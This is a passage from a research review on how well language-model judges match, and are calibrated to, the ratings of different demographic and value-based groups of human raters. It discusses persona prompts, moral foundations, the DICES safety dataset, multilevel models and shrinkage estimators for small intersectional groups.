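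Schäfer and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with a method that doesn't depend on the number of raters per text. They measured how far GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were from each rater's, and used regression to separate the effects of the raters' traits. On offensiveness, the models' ratings were 0.22 and 0.19 steps further from Black raters' ratings than from White raters'. On politeness, the differences were 0.14 and 0.15. These are small on a five-step scale, and demographic traits explained little of the variation in distance.

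The models' usual tendency to match White, college-educated raters best is weakest on offensiveness, the task closest to moral judgement. On that task, only 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.023, and 9 of the 12 were closest to people with no more than a high-school education.

### What a profile changes

Adding a profile made almost no difference to instruction-tuned models on average, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Five of the twelve models moved closer to the groups named in their profiles, five moved further away and two stayed where they were.

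Compared with prompts that gave no information about the rater, profiles improved the match with White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They worsened it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for a single trait was 0.033, for Black raters. For profiles with two traits, the score rose by 0.009 for White men and fell by 0.019 for Black men. Those two changes average −0.005, which looks like no effect.

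Most of the harm came from the offensiveness ratings, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The politeness ratings showed no such harm. Sparse ratings are less of a problem for these losses, because the scores with and without a profile use the same raters. When Occhipinti and colleagues resampled both raters and models, the 95% interval for the loss for Black women was 0.051 to 0.132.

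Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles move judges towards majority groups and away from minority groups. This holds for race but not for education, where the match got worse for people with graduate degrees and better for people with a high-school education. The gains also depend on the prompt's wording. When the model described itself in an interview instead of receiving a profile, the match got worse for all sixteen groups, including White raters and men. The loss for Black raters is therefore better supported than the gain for White raters.

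### Stereotypes and judges that start too high

To find out why profiles do harm, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's mean rating lies from the mean of all raters with how far the group's profile moves the model's mean rating. If the model accurately reproduced the group's difference from raters overall, the two numbers should be about equal. The table gives both for instruction-tuned models on offensiveness, where 0.25 is one step of the scale.

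| Group | Real difference | Shift from profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Black men | +0.061 | +0.063 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |

The women's row is the clearest evidence of a stereotype. Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models rated them as more offensive when given a woman's profile. Pei and Jurgens (2023), who collected these ratings for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, also found no significant difference between men and women on offensiveness. On politeness, Asian raters gave lower ratings than average (−0.027), but their profile raised the models' ratings (+0.029).

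Stereotypes explain less of the loss for Black raters. Their profile raised the models' mean rating by 0.080, or 0.32 steps, and worsened the match by 0.074, or 0.30 steps. Nearly all of the shift therefore moved the models away from Black raters' ratings, which can happen only if the models already rated most of the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did. From that starting point, even a perfectly accurate shift would worsen the match. For example, the profile for Black men raised the models' ratings by almost exactly the right amount, and the match still got worse.

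The change in similarity thus combines the model's overall error with its error in judging the difference between groups. On politeness, the overall error is in the opposite direction. Without a profile, the models gave the emails a mean rating of 0.38, while people gave them 0.58, so almost any increase in the ratings improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the models' ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

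### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Without a profile, instruction-tuned models matched people better than their base versions did, with an average similarity 0.077 higher. Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, though, and raised the base models' average match with every group. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones tended to match people better (a correlation of 0.85), but across all 23 models the effect of a profile was almost uncorrelated with size (0.016).

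Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, so a profile might raise their score just by reshaping a nearly flat distribution. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's most probable option was the group's most common rating. By this measure, the average gain for base models grew from 0.014 to 0.032, so profiles do change which option is most probable.

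Base models overrated offensiveness, and most profiles lowered their ratings, including the profile for women, whose own ratings didn't differ from the average. Part of the gain therefore again came from correcting a general error, so it doesn't establish that base models understand the groups.

A control with irrelevant profiles would help separate the two, but the study has none. Schäfer and colleagues ran one on GPT-4o and Claude, using profiles that gave a height, a zodiac sign and a house number. These profiles changed the ratings about as much as demographic profiles did, and sometimes more, although no particular height or zodiac sign had a consistent effect. A base model might do better with any profile, even an irrelevant one.

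The matched pairs suggest that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects, since both models in each pair share the same original training. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported a related change in models trained on human feedback, which moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Asking the models to answer as members of a group only modestly improved their match with that group's opinions.

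### More than two attributes

Occhipinti and colleagues limited each profile to two traits because too few raters share three or four. A judge's accuracy for, say, Black women over 60 with a college degree therefore remains unknown.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five small open models with every combination of up to nine rater traits, on five tasks. Agreement with human ratings peaked at one to three traits and was lower with all of them. On toxicity, for example, Mistral's agreement (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether the rater was LGBTQ.

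Part of this pattern comes from reporting the best combination for each number of traits. Eight traits make 28 pairs but only one full set, so pairs have 28 chances to do well by luck. This selection can't explain the whole decline, because sets of four have 70 chances and still did worse than the best smaller sets.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that race was the only trait that could improve agreement on offensiveness, and only for two of the five models. This may be consistent with the harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found on the same comments, because agreement across all raters depends mostly on White raters, and a gain for them could hide a loss for Black raters.

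A longer profile may add little. Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on these ratings and found that demographic traits helped much less than an ID number for each rater. The traits helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits was unique, so that the profile worked like an ID. With raters who weren't in the training data, neither traits nor IDs gave any real improvement over the text alone.

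### Why similarity is not calibration

With two options instead of five, the similarity *s* equals 1 minus DistCE, so it can rank a miscalibrated judge above a calibrated one. A judge whose probability of condemnation is 0.10 too high on every case has a similarity of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.10. A judge that is 0.20 too high on half of the cases in each probability band and 0.20 too low on the rest has a similarity of 0.80 but an ECE of zero.

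Similarity can also give higher scores to overconfident judges. Where a group has one rater per text, a judge scores best on average by putting all its probability on the group's median rating, even if the group is divided. This favours instruction-tuned models, whose distributions are about as concentrated as an 84/16 split between two options, and may explain some of their 0.077 lead.

Instruction tuning looks worse in tests of calibration itself. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked models whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Instruction tuning generally made the models better at ranking people by income but worsened the calibration of their answer-token probabilities. GPT-4o mini's ECE was 0.24 when the researchers read its answer tokens but 0.05 when they asked it for a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident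 in Their Own Responses* (2026) reported that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but ECE by 13.1%.

The ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used would support a rough calibration check. An evaluator could add up the model's probabilities for C, D and E and compare the total with the share of a group's ratings at C or above. In the example, that total is 0.42 with the man's profile and 0.03 with the woman's, while half of each group chose C or above. The evaluator would then pool comments with similar totals. Black raters gave roughly 1,500 of the offensiveness ratings, but there were only about 30 of these raters, each rating 50 comments.

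### From offensiveness to moral verdicts

Of the three tasks, rating offensiveness is the closest to moral judgement. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) argue that calling language offensive is itself a moral judgement, and offer some evidence. They had about 4,300 people in 21 countries rate comments and fill in a questionnaire on moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm rated comments as more offensive, and such values partly explained the differences between regions. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

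Offensiveness differs from condemnation. Someone can find a joke offensive without thinking that the person who told it did wrong, or condemn a polite lie that contains no offensive word. The two kinds of judgment may also divide different groups. Black raters found the comments more offensive than other raters did, but we can't infer from this how they would judge a man who misses his brother's wedding. We therefore shouldn't assume that race effects have the same size or direction for moral judges.

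The general error is more likely to carry over. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas under personas that varied in age, gender, country, politics and personality. People's judgements centred on the neutral point, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick blamed the dilemma's author more than the other party under every persona and without one, and the personas changed only the size of that difference.

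Models also exaggerate on moral questions. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) had models predict how Republicans and Democrats would answer a questionnaire on moral values. All the models overstated the difference between the parties more than people did when making the same predictions.

Occhipinti and colleagues read every rating from a single step with no reasoning, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently. Reasoning may not help, however. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason towards checkable answers were worse at predicting how raters would split, particularly on items where raters disagreed most.

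## Grouping raters by values instead of demographics

Age, race and gender explained little of how people rated offensive comments and work emails. Two women of the same age may disagree about whether a man was wrong to miss his brother's wedding for work, because only one of them puts family loyalty first. On Reddit dilemmas, Russo and colleagues matched the human vote more closely when they used values taken from commenters' explanations than when they used commenters' ages and genders. Checking a moral judge against groups of raters who share values might therefore reveal errors that checking it against demographic groups misses.

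Researchers often measure moral values with questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to a few basic concerns. Care and fairness are called individualising foundations because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are called binding foundations because they concern duties to a group. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) cites earlier research in which people across the political spectrum endorsed the individualising foundations, while fewer people endorsed the binding ones. A newer questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit), which makes six foundations.

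### Acceptability ratings in the canceling study

In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) studied "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities online. Their 57 volunteers (30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers) filled in a 30-item moral foundations questionnaire and watched a news report on each of six controversies. They then rated YouTube comments about the celebrities from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). Together they made 11,935 annotations of 2,094 comments. Their ratings are closer to moral verdicts than offensiveness ratings are, because they judged whether each comment was morally acceptable.

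Lo and colleagues found no significant correlation between the raters' foundation scores and their gender, age or type (student, activist or researcher). This is weak evidence that values are independent of demographics. With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.30 almost 40% of the time. The raters were also too similar for a fair test, since two thirds were Italian and only three were older than millennials.

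The researchers then clustered the raters by their five foundation scores. Their method starts with each person alone and keeps merging the most similar clusters. They stopped at two clusters, with 41 and 16 people, based on three standard indices of cluster quality. People in the smaller cluster cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. This cluster included only 2 of the 17 activists but 14 of the other 40 raters, so values and type of rater may be related after all.

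The table gives the average unacceptability rating by cluster and by gender.

| Comments about | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.12 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Kanye West | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Lizzo | 2.72 | 2.59 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
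| All six | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 2.07 |

The two clusters have the same average over all the comments because their differences on particular celebrities cancel out. A judge that gave the larger cluster's average for each celebrity would match the smaller cluster's overall average, but for that cluster it would rate comments about DeGeneres 0.22 too low and comments about Lizzo 0.13 too high. A check on value groups therefore has to cover groups of cases within them too, such as comments about DeGeneres rated by people with strong binding values.

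Lo and colleagues conclude that morality drives disagreement about particular celebrities more than gender does. The averages don't support this, since the typical gap for one celebrity is 0.12 both between the clusters and between men and women. The conclusion is based on significance tests, which found that the clusters' ratings of unacceptability differed for four of the six celebrities. But those tests treat every rating as independent, and the smaller cluster's roughly 560 ratings per celebrity come from 16 people, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

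Lo and colleagues had six small language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, rate the same comments and compared each model's ratings with the majority vote in each cluster. OLMo was closer to the larger cluster for five of the six celebrities, and OPT-IML was closer to the smaller cluster in four cases out of five. These patterns could easily be due to chance. A model with no leaning would be closer to the same cluster at least five times out of six with probability 0.22, so we would expect about one of the six models to do so. The smaller cluster's majority vote is also unreliable, because on average only 1.6 of its members rated each comment. The models gave ratings instead of probabilities, so the comparison can't show whether they were calibrated for either cluster.

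### Seeing different values in the same text

Raters may reach different verdicts because they notice different moral issues in a case. Ren and colleagues studied this with 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled by moral foundation. For each foundation, the raters marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue (such as loyalty), the corresponding vice (betrayal) or neither. The researchers trained a language model to predict these labels, first from the text alone and then with learned weights for each rater. The table gives the model's F1 score, averaged over virtue and vice. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones.

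| Foundation | Share of labels that found it present | F1 from text alone | Gain from modelling raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 9% | 37 | 24 |
| Authority | 14% | 39 | 20 |
| Loyalty | 14% | 46 | 11 |
| Care | 20% | 56 | 10 |
| Fairness | 19% | 59 | 7 |

(The paper's summary gives a gain of 19 for purity, but its separate scores for virtue and vice imply 24.)

The raters agreed least on the binding foundations, and modelling each rater individually helped most there. Ren and colleagues see this as a sign that the binding foundations are more ambiguous. However, the gain for loyalty was barely larger than for care, and gains were largest where the original model was worst, so the binding foundations may simply have had more room for improvement.

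Part of the gain also reflects labelling habits. A simpler version of the model, which learned only how readily each rater used each label, achieved about 40% of the overall improvement. Ren and colleagues had no access to the raters' questionnaire scores, so they couldn't test whether people who value purity see it in more tweets.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans how strongly posts on X expressed each of 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They also had data on the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value predicted how strongly they saw it in the posts. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests. Ratings differed by political party for six values and by age for only one.

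This supports grouping raters by values, but the support is weaker for moral verdicts than the count suggests. The eight values were dominance, wealth, achievement, independent thought, independent action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. Caring, tolerance and concern for equality, which are closer to the individualising foundations, were not among them. The raters also reported what a post expressed, and two people can agree that a post expresses tradition but disagree about whether the post is right.

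### Moral orientation and strength of reaction

When a judge is wrong about a value group's verdicts, it may be weighing the wrong considerations, or it may be weighing the right ones too strongly or too weakly. Chun tries to separate these errors in ratings of comments about different categories of people. For each category, the method estimates how strongly each of six moral foundations predicts the severity of human ratings, which gives a list of weights *R*. A second list, *C*, does the same for the model's ratings. Moral orientation compares the directions of the two lists:

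$$\text{MOF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{R \cdot C}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert C\rVert}\right)$$

It is 1 if the model weighs the foundations in the same proportions as people do. What Chun calls calibration error compares the weights themselves:

$$\text{Vector RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}(C_k - R_k)^2}$$

As noted earlier, "calibration" here means strength of reaction, not a match between probabilities and verdict rates.

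The orientation and error measures overlap, because error is meant to measure how strongly a judge reacts but also rises when the judge weighs the wrong foundations. Suppose people give care a weight of 0.4, fairness 0.3, and the other foundations zero. A judge that gives care 0.8 and fairness 0.6 has perfect orientation and an error of 0.20. A judge that gives weight only to purity (0.4) and authority (0.3) reacts as strongly as people do, but its error is 0.29.

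This affects the failure that worries Chun most, in which a judge has poor orientation but low error, so it looks sound on aggregate measures. Under the formula, this failure can happen only when the human weights and the judge's weights are both small. The direction of small weights is hard to estimate, so some of these failures may be noise.

Chun also found that orientation and strength are more closely linked in people than in models. As orientation improved, the error fell about five times as steeply among human raters as among models. Chun suggests that people learn what matters and how strongly to react through the same social experience, while models learn the two in separate stages of training. The study is observational, and Chun presents this explanation as a hypothesis to test.

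The distinction between the two errors is still useful, because a judge can reach the same verdict as most people for different reasons. The models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* usually gave the majority's label, but they put different weight than people did on harm, promise-keeping and what people deserve. Such a judge could fail on cases where those considerations conflict. Chun uses one list of human weights per category, pooled over all raters. Separate lists for people with strong and weak binding values would show which group's concerns a judge follows.

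### Which groups capture more disagreement

Evidence is mixed on whether value groups capture disagreement better than demographic groups. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) sorted the raters from their international study of offensiveness into six clusters by their answers to the newer moral foundations questionnaire. For each cluster, they measured how much members agreed with one another on how offensive comments were, and divided this by how much members agreed with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

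Geographical regions did better on this test than moral clusters. The ratios for regions ranged from 1.00 to 1.36, and six of the eight were significantly above 1. For moral clusters they ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, and only one of the six was significantly above 1. The cluster with the lowest ratio contained the people who agreed least with the questionnaire's statements. Its members agreed with one another less than with everyone else.

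The clustering may be part of the problem. One cluster contained the people who agreed most with statements about every foundation, so the clusters partly reflect how readily people agree with questionnaire statements in general. Clustering people by the relative importance they give each foundation would reduce this effect.

Foundation scores are also weak predictors of individual ratings. In their earlier analysis of the same raters, Davani and colleagues found that a person one point above their country's average on care rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive on a five-point scale. The figure for purity was 0.05. Even the largest possible difference on care, four points, would correspond to a difference of 0.56 points in the offensiveness rating.

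Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, report much better results for values, but they infer the values from people's ratings instead of using a questionnaire. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them.
2. A second model learns to predict ratings from an item and a value profile.
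3. An algorithm chooses a few profiles from 100 candidates and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's past ratings, so that the overall prediction error is as low as possible.
4. New raters join the cluster that best fits some of their ratings, and the researchers test the predictions on the rest.

On three large datasets, these clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic trait, while using no more groups than that trait. Two clusters beat grouping by country on ratings of chatbot conversations. Four clusters beat grouping by religiosity on hate speech ratings and grouping by ideology on a US opinion survey. On the survey, the clusters largely reproduced the split between liberals and conservatives, although the algorithm had no access to ideology. On the chatbot conversations, they cut across all the demographic groups.

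The comparison gives the value clusters an advantage, because the algorithm assigns people to them using their own ratings, while demographic groups don't use those ratings. The comparison also includes no human moral judgements. Sorensen and colleagues tested a dataset of moral judgements, but its "raters" are abstract values, rights and duties, which have no demographics to compare.

Sorensen and colleagues also report that their prediction models are well calibrated, with calibration plots close to the diagonal. The plots don't separate the clusters, so they don't show whether the models are calibrated within each one.

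### Groups built from the verdicts being tested

Grouping raters by their verdicts can make a perfectly calibrated judge look miscalibrated. Suppose every rater condemns every act with a probability of 50%, independently of everyone else, and a judge correctly states 50%. An auditor collects ten verdicts from each rater and splits the raters into a strict half and a lenient half. By chance, the strict half will have condemned about 62% of the time and the lenient half about 38%. If the auditor checks calibration on those same verdicts, the judge appears to be off by 12 percentage points for both halves. On ten new cases, both halves would condemn about 50% of the time, and the apparent error would disappear.

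Sorensen and colleagues avoid this error by testing on ratings that they didn't use to form the clusters. But the groups may still have little to do with values. In the chatbot data, the two clusters mainly separated people who were highly tolerant of offensive language from people who were sensitive to it. A judge that gives one number per case can't fit both groups, so its error shows only that some people are stricter than others. The written profile may offer a moral explanation, but Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings.

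A questionnaire avoids both problems because it doesn't use the verdicts being tested, but each rater has to answer 30 or more extra questions, and researchers can't easily add these answers to old Reddit votes. As a compromise, Epstein and colleagues asked each person to rate 25 items chosen from posts that had divided an earlier panel. Using these answers raised the average correlation between a model's predictions and individual people's ratings from 0.29 to 0.33. Because the answers are ratings of posts, groups based on them could again reflect rating habits more than values.

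An auditor can avoid clustering raters, since multicalibration allows groups to overlap. The groups could include everyone above the median on purity, everyone above the median on loyalty, women, and people over 60. Fixing the cut-offs in advance would prevent the auditor from choosing groups that make the judge look good or bad.

Including both value and demographic groups also makes sense because Sorensen and colleagues generally got their best predictions from using both. They argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they didn't choose, but they still recommend collecting demographic data to check for disparities.

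## Intersections of groups in safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Each trait added to a group's definition leaves fewer raters in the group, so checking intersections requires unusually many people to judge the same cases. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings on that scale, from people who judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe and reported their own demographics. The dataset has two parts.

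| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 | 123 |
| Raters excluded as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after exclusions |
| Countries | US and India | US |

In DICES-350, each of the 104 raters left after exclusions judged all 350 conversations, giving 36,400 ratings. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters were 57 women and 47 men, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Aroyo and colleagues recruited for balance across race and age, but dividing the raters by gender, five racial groups and three age groups leaves an average of 3.5 people in each of the 30 combinations.

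Raters could label a reply "unsafe" without considering it morally wrong. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, and raters answered 16 questions about its last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements of brands or celebrities. One "yes" made the reply unsafe, so small differences in how often raters answer "yes" can become large differences in how many replies they call unsafe. A rater who answers "yes" at random to 2% of questions would call 28% of replies unsafe, and one who does so for 5% would call 56% unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that raters judged the whole conversation when they should have judged only the last reply.

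Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example of how far groups can differ. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. If a judge gave the pooled rate of 0.59 as its estimate, that estimate would be 0.11 too low for Black raters and 0.23 too high for White raters.

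More recent work has tested language models' agreement with human raters on these conversations, but not their calibration. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of three human ratings with a model's and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The failures were narrow and mostly involved Latino raters. Agreement among the human raters was itself low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

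### Multilevel models of the ratings

Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. They wanted to separate the effects of demographics from two other sources of variation: some raters are strict about everything, and some conversations offend almost everyone. A multilevel model gives each rater and each conversation a term of its own. In simplified form, the score that rater *i* gives conversation *j* is

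$$\text{score}_{ij} = r_i + c_j + \beta_{\text{race}} + \beta_{\text{gender}} + \beta_{\text{age}} + \beta_{\text{education}} + e_{ij}$$

where *r* is the rater's general strictness, *c* is how objectionable the conversation is and *e* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A low score produces the rating "safe", a middling one "unsure" and a high one "unsafe". The model estimates the cut-offs between them. If a group has a 33% chance of rating a conversation unsafe, adding 0.5 to its score raises that to 52%.

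This version is additive, so being a woman shifts the score by the same amount for every race. The intersectional version adds a term for each combination of race with gender, age and education. It also combines race with either the round of data collection or the severity of the conversation. Experts rated severity for about half of the conversations.

The model treats the rater terms as draws from one bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. A rater with few ratings therefore gets an estimate close to the average, while one with 350 ratings gets an estimate close to their own record. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

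Homan and colleagues applied much weaker shrinkage to the demographic terms. Their Bayesian models start each coefficient with a broad prior distribution centred on zero, which the data then update. Estimates for small cells mostly get wide intervals instead of being pulled strongly toward zero. For example, the data had almost no information about South Asian raters in the second round, so the estimate stayed at zero with an interval from −3.3 to 3.2.

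### Race alone and in combination

The table compares the two versions on the conversations with severity ratings. Positive coefficients mean more "unsafe" ratings, and brackets contain 95% intervals. White raters and men are the reference groups.

| Term | Additive model | Intersectional model |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 1.15 (0.82 to 1.51) | 0.56 (0.07 to 1.03) |
| East Asian | −0.45 (−0.82 to −0.08) | 0.24 (−0.36 to 0.86) |
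| Indigenous | 0.91 (0.26 to 1.54) | 0.37 (−0.69 to 1.46) |
| Black | 0.26 (−0.13 to 0.63) | 0.20 (−0.36 to 0.75) |
| Women | 0.21 (−0.05 to 0.46) | 0.16 (−0.24 to 0.58) |
| Older age | −0.31 (−0.44 to −0.18) | −0.60 (−0.82 to −0.37) |
| East Asian × woman | | −0.77 (−1.50 to −0.09) |
| South Asian × woman | | 0.52 (−0.07 to 1.15) |
| Indigenous × severity | | 0.23 (0.03 to 0.43) |
| Indigenous × no college | | 1.14 (−0.23 to 2.75) |

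(The paper also exponentiates these coefficients and calls the results odds ratios. That would be right for a logistic model, but the model it describes is a probit model.)

Homan and colleagues conclude that race affected the ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. The best example is East Asian raters. If White men and White women each had a 33% chance of rating a conversation unsafe, the coefficients would imply a 42% chance for otherwise similar East Asian men and 16% for East Asian women. Correcting a judge for race and gender separately would not capture this interaction, as in the earlier example of four cells whose errors cancel. Indigenous raters reacted more strongly than White raters to severe conversations, but the study included only ten Indigenous raters.

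The conclusion is too strong, however. In the additive model, South Asian, East Asian and Indigenous raters all differ from White raters, with intervals that exclude zero. The race coefficients are smaller in the intersectional model partly because they compare only college-educated men there, with separate terms for everyone else, while the additive model compares races across all raters. Even among college-educated men, the interval for South Asian raters excludes zero. Race differences did exist on average, but a single coefficient per race described some of them badly. The South Asian coefficient probably also reflects differences between India and the US, since the model has no term for country.

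The versions with and without intersections predicted ratings about equally well. On the full data, the intersections improved the log score, the sum of the log probabilities given to held-out ratings, from −47,374 to −47,349. This raises the probability given to a typical rating by about 0.03%. With severity included, the improvement was only about 4 points.

This result leaves open whether intersections matter, because the test holds out one rating at a time and the model has already learned the rater's strictness from that person's other ratings. If East Asian women are more lenient than their race and gender would suggest, the model's terms for individual raters absorb the difference. A moral judge usually has to predict people's verdicts from their traits alone, so a fairer test would hold out all of a rater's ratings.

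Raters differed widely in strictness even after the model accounted for demographics. The standard deviation between raters was about 0.85, compared with 0.73 between conversations. If a third of ratings are unsafe overall, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average calls about 56% of conversations unsafe, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient calls about 11% unsafe. With differences this large, the average of three or four raters is a poor estimate for their group.

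### Shrinkage in a small cell

A common remedy is to apply strong shrinkage to the cells themselves. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, derive one version, called empirical Bayes. If *z* is the raw rate in cell *g* and *μ* is the overall rate, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(z_g - \mu)$$

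where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across cells and *σ_g* is the sampling error of the cell's raw rate. The fraction is the weight that the cell's own data get. It is close to 1 for a large cell and close to 0 for a small one.

Suppose 35% of all ratings in a probability band are "unsafe", but in one cell 60% are. Suppose also that true rates vary between cells with a standard deviation of 0.05. Raters within a cell vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, roughly what Homan and colleagues' estimates imply. If each person rates many conversations, the sampling error in a cell's rate is about 0.20 divided by the square root of its number of raters.

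| Raters in cell | Sampling error | Weight on cell's own data | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

This is a reasonable assumption across many cells. If true rates rarely differ from the average by more than 0.10, four raters with a raw rate of 0.60 probably just happen to be strict.

But some cells may really differ that much. Suppose the true rate in the four-rater cell is 0.60 and the judge predicts 0.35 for every group. The judge is 0.25 too low for this group, but measured against the shrunken estimate, its error is only 0.05, which would pass a tolerance of 0.05. The 95% interval around the estimate runs from 0.31 to 0.49, which excludes the true rate. The interval is narrow because the formula estimates *τ* from all the cells, and most of them are alike. A judge that reflects the majority is also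 likely to predict a rate near the overall one, so shrinkage moves the estimate towards the judge's prediction and hides the miscalibration an auditor is looking for.

An auditor can instead shrink each cell towards the rate predicted from its race, gender and age separately. This preserves differences between men and women, or between young and old, but in the four-cell example it would still pull every cell towards 0.60 and hide the entire error. Shrunken estimates help an auditor decide which groups need more raters, but they are a poor basis for declaring a small group well served, at least when the auditor doesn't also report the raw rates.

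### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues designed a more flexible method for groups with fewer than 25 observations. They tested it on hospital records of diabetes patients, using a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. A sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

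The method starts with the raw result, such as the model's accuracy, for each combination of race, age and gender. It then fits a regression that predicts these results from the three attributes, an indicator for each full combination, and other features such as earlier hospital visits. The regression gives larger groups more weight. Without a penalty on the coefficients, it would reproduce the raw results. A larger penalty shrinks the estimates closer to a single value for all groups, and cross-validation is used to set its size.

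Herlihy and colleagues drew their samples from almost 74,000 admissions, so they could compare each estimate with the result in the full data. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw results over 20 samples and six performance measures, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two classical shrinkage methods, empirical Bayes and James–Stein, were about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to construct confidence intervals for them in this setting.

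These gains are averages over groups, so errors for an unusual group could still be large. When Herlihy and colleagues applied the method to speech recognition, it pulled the estimates for Black men, who had the most recognition errors, and White women, who had the fewest, towards the mean.

None of the six measures assessed calibration. The method assumes that the raw result is right on average. This holds for the average gap between a group's verdicts and the judge's stated probabilities, but not for ECE, because it uses absolute gaps, which chance inflates in small groups. An auditor should therefore apply the regression to signed errors within each probability band.

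The speech data also show how repeated measurements of the same people can mislead. The 4,282 audio clips came from only 105 speakers. Treating the clips as independent gave strong evidence (p below 0.001) of an interaction between race and gender. After averaging each speaker's clips, Herlihy and colleagues found evidence of separate race and gender effects but not of an interaction. DICES-350 also has many measurements per person, with 36,400 ratings from 104 people.

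### More raters or more conversations

With a fixed budget, researchers can pay for more raters per conversation or for more conversations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this choice by resampling DICES-350 and two other datasets. They simulated one model that answers like the human raters and a second in which they randomly changed 30% of the answers. They then looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to reliably tell the two apart, and the best balance between raters per conversation and number of conversations.

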